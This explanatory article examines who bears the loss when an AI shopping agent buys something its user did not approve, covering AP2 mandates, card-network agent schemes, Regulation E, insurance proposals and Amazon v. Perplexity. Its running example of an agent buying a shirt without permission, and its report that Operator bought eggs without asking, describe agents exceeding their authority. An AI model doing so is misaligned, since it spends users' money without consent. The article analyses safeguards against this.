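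EU payment rules usually require strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the approval must be tied to the amount and the recipient. This would normally stop an agent from completing a purchase while its user was asleep. But banks may skip the check for a limited number of consecutive online payments of up to €30 each, so an agent could still buy a cheap shirt without it.

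The UK is reconsidering its version of these rules. TechRound reports that the Treasury is working on authentication reform and payments by AI agents. The Competition and Markets Authority says existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. A shop therefore can't blame its software for misleading a customer, but the authority's position doesn't settle who pays when the customer's own software makes a mistake.

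British retailers don't agree on who should bear the loss either. In a survey by The Payments Association, a trade body, 58% of online merchants believed agents had already bought from them. Asked who should be liable for a disputed £2,000 AI purchase, 24% said it would depend on the circumstances, 21% preferred to share the liability, and 18% chose the AI vendor.

The EU's new product liability directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. It could apply to an agent that deleted someone's family photos, but not to one that ordered an unwanted shirt.

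### How Google's protocol records a limit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, is meant to let the retailer and the payment service see limits that would otherwise stay with the agent's provider. It uses records called mandates, which carry digital signatures, so that anyone can check who approved a record and whether it has changed since. In the version that Google published in September 2025, an agent buys something for an absent user in these steps:

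1. The agent turns the request into an Intent Mandate. This can list the permitted shops and products, whether the item must be refundable, and when the permission expires. It also contains a description in ordinary words.
2. The user reads the mandate and signs it.
3. When the agent finds a match, the retailer signs a Cart Mandate that states the items and the price.
4. A Payment Mandate tells the card network and the user's bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

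If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign that instead. An Intent Mandate can also require this confirmation, and must do so if the user hasn't signed the mandate.

In the shirt case, the user signed nothing that allowed a purchase. The agent could fill a basket and the retailer could sign it, but anyone who checked for the user's signed approval would find none and could refuse the payment. This check is safer than relying on the model to ask first, which Operator failed to do when it bought the eggs.

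AP2 protects only payments that use it, so the agent could still pay with a saved card on an ordinary checkout page. The translation in step 1 can also go wrong. If the agent wrote "buy a shirt under $30" and the user signed without reading carefully, the mandate would be strong evidence for the retailer.

Luitel proposes a fuller system. The provider would keep the original words beside the structured limits so that an investigator could compare them. For the shirt, the limits might be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and not authorize another agent to buy. Every company would store the same short-lived reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the limits before taking the order. The user would then get a receipt saying that the agent had tried to check out and that the system had blocked it.

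### What the card networks check

Visa and Mastercard have schemes that overlap with AP2 but begin by identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a website, and the signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. A retailer could use this to let the shirt agent browse but not pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent its own card token, which only that agent can use, and only under conditions the user has agreed to.

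| Scheme | Main thing it proves | How it could stop the shirt purchase |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the user approved | No signed approval for the purchase |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is visiting, and whether it is there to pay | The agent has permission only to browse |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Which agent is using the card | The user's conditions rule out the purchase |

Knowing which agent placed an order helps against impostors, but it would not have stopped the shirt agent, which the user had chosen and connected to the shop. To stop it, the retailer or the network would also have had to know what the user wanted that day. TechRound also reports that many of these protocols are not yet widely available in the UK.

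### What proof is worth

With signed records, the shirt dispute would no longer depend on whose account of the instruction was true. But as Luitel points out, AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence.

The value of the evidence would depend on whether the card was credit or debit. With a credit card, a signed "no purchase" rule that the retailer could read would make it hard to argue that the agent had apparent authority. With a debit card, the user could prove that the agent had exceeded its authority and still lose, because the commentary to Regulation E makes the consumer liable in that situation. Better records wouldn't help unless the rule changed or the bank agreed to refund more than it has to.

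Private contracts already provide some protection. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. Kiplinger also suggests giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. If the account has no overdraft, the agent can't lose more than that balance, whatever the law turns out to be.

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a more ambitious idea, the Agentic Risk Standard. Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies proposed it in April 2026. For a job such as writing a report, a neutral account would hold the agent's fee until somebody had verified the work. For a job that involves the user's money, the provider would have to put up collateral first, and an insurer could charge a premium and promise to repay the user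 if the agent failed.

An insurer would have to know how often agents fail. If an agent wrongly bought a $28 shirt once in 100 tasks, the insurer would need at least 28 cents per task to break even. If it happened once in 10,000 tasks, the insurer would need at least 0.28 cents. The insurer can't tell from incident reports which rate is closer to the truth, and the researchers expect pricing to be the main difficulty. The insurer would also need records like AP2's, since some customers who regret a purchase will claim they never asked for it.

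### The banks' warning

NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report on shopping agents on 22 September 2026. The banks supported the technology but warned that it was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They reported that customers fear agents will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or fall for scams, and don't know whom to turn to if something goes wrong.

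The banks also objected to agents that type card details straight into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They also want customers and merchants to be free to choose among services that work together.

Banks have good reason to ask for disclosure, because they handle disputes and often can't tell a customer from the customer's agent. But none of the reported proposals commits a bank to refund the shirt. Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter of Nametag as saying that once customers have let an AI act for them, banks hold them responsible. Painter has a commercial interest, since Nametag sells identity checks, but his view matches the commentary to Regulation E.

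### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some retailers want to keep outside agents away altogether. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome, before and after Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional shopping assistant. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself to websites, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge found the case close but ordered Perplexity to stop.

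The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. The assistant runs in the user's browser, sends screenshots to Perplexity and gets instructions back. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers direct the assistant. Perplexity replied that the assistant is software with no intent apart from the user's. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. They were also wary of a reading of the law that could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using the assistant.

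Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged this result. They asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. People should be able to choose the software they browse with, and hacking law is a harsh tool to use against them.

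But the winning argument could hurt the same users in a payment dispute. If the assistant has no intent and the user is the one who enters the shop, a bank can argue that the user also bought the shirt. The decision doesn't require that conclusion, because the judges confined it to the hacking laws and the facts before them. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other ways, including tort claims for harm the assistant causes.

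The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since relied on those terms. It asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). That accusation could matter because the August decision applies only to the facts before the judges. The case is back in the district court and remains undecided.

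Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse the same weekend, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that passwords and payment methods go into secure storage, where Muse can't see them.

Amazon has a reasonable point about identification, since a shop must recognise an agent to respect its limits. But Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it sells its own agents and Muse bypasses the personalised pages where Amazon recommends products. Once agents identify themselves, a shop can use that information to check their limits or to block competitors' agents.

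### The AI AGENT Act and NIST

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) would require agents to register and large platforms to give them access. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee the same day. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Under Senator Warner's proposal, users could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop and manage accounts for them on the same terms they would get themselves. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, record their agents' actions in real time, follow users' instructions and avoid self-dealing. A platform could demand security measures and revoke a malicious agent's access, but couldn't simply shut out rivals. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reports that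 the June draft covered only platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, which would have exempted many clothes shops.

Buying the shirt would break the duty to follow instructions, and the commission could seek penalties from the provider, but that wouldn't necessarily get the user's money back. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill doesn't address when an agent legally binds its user, or how to divide a loss among the consumer, seller, platform and provider. The bill also doesn't deal with agents that work through the user's own browser, which is how Perplexity's assistant shops.

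The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) choose or write standards for proving that a user delegated authority and for recording what the agent did with it. NIST has already started on part of this with a draft paper, published in February 2026, on how an agent can prove its identity and connect its authority to a person. In August it was still reviewing the comments. Luitel notes that the first phase covers only agents working inside organisations, which control both the agents and the systems they use. The work doesn't yet cover an agent that uses a company's checkout on a consumer's behalf, though NIST may turn to consumer agents later.
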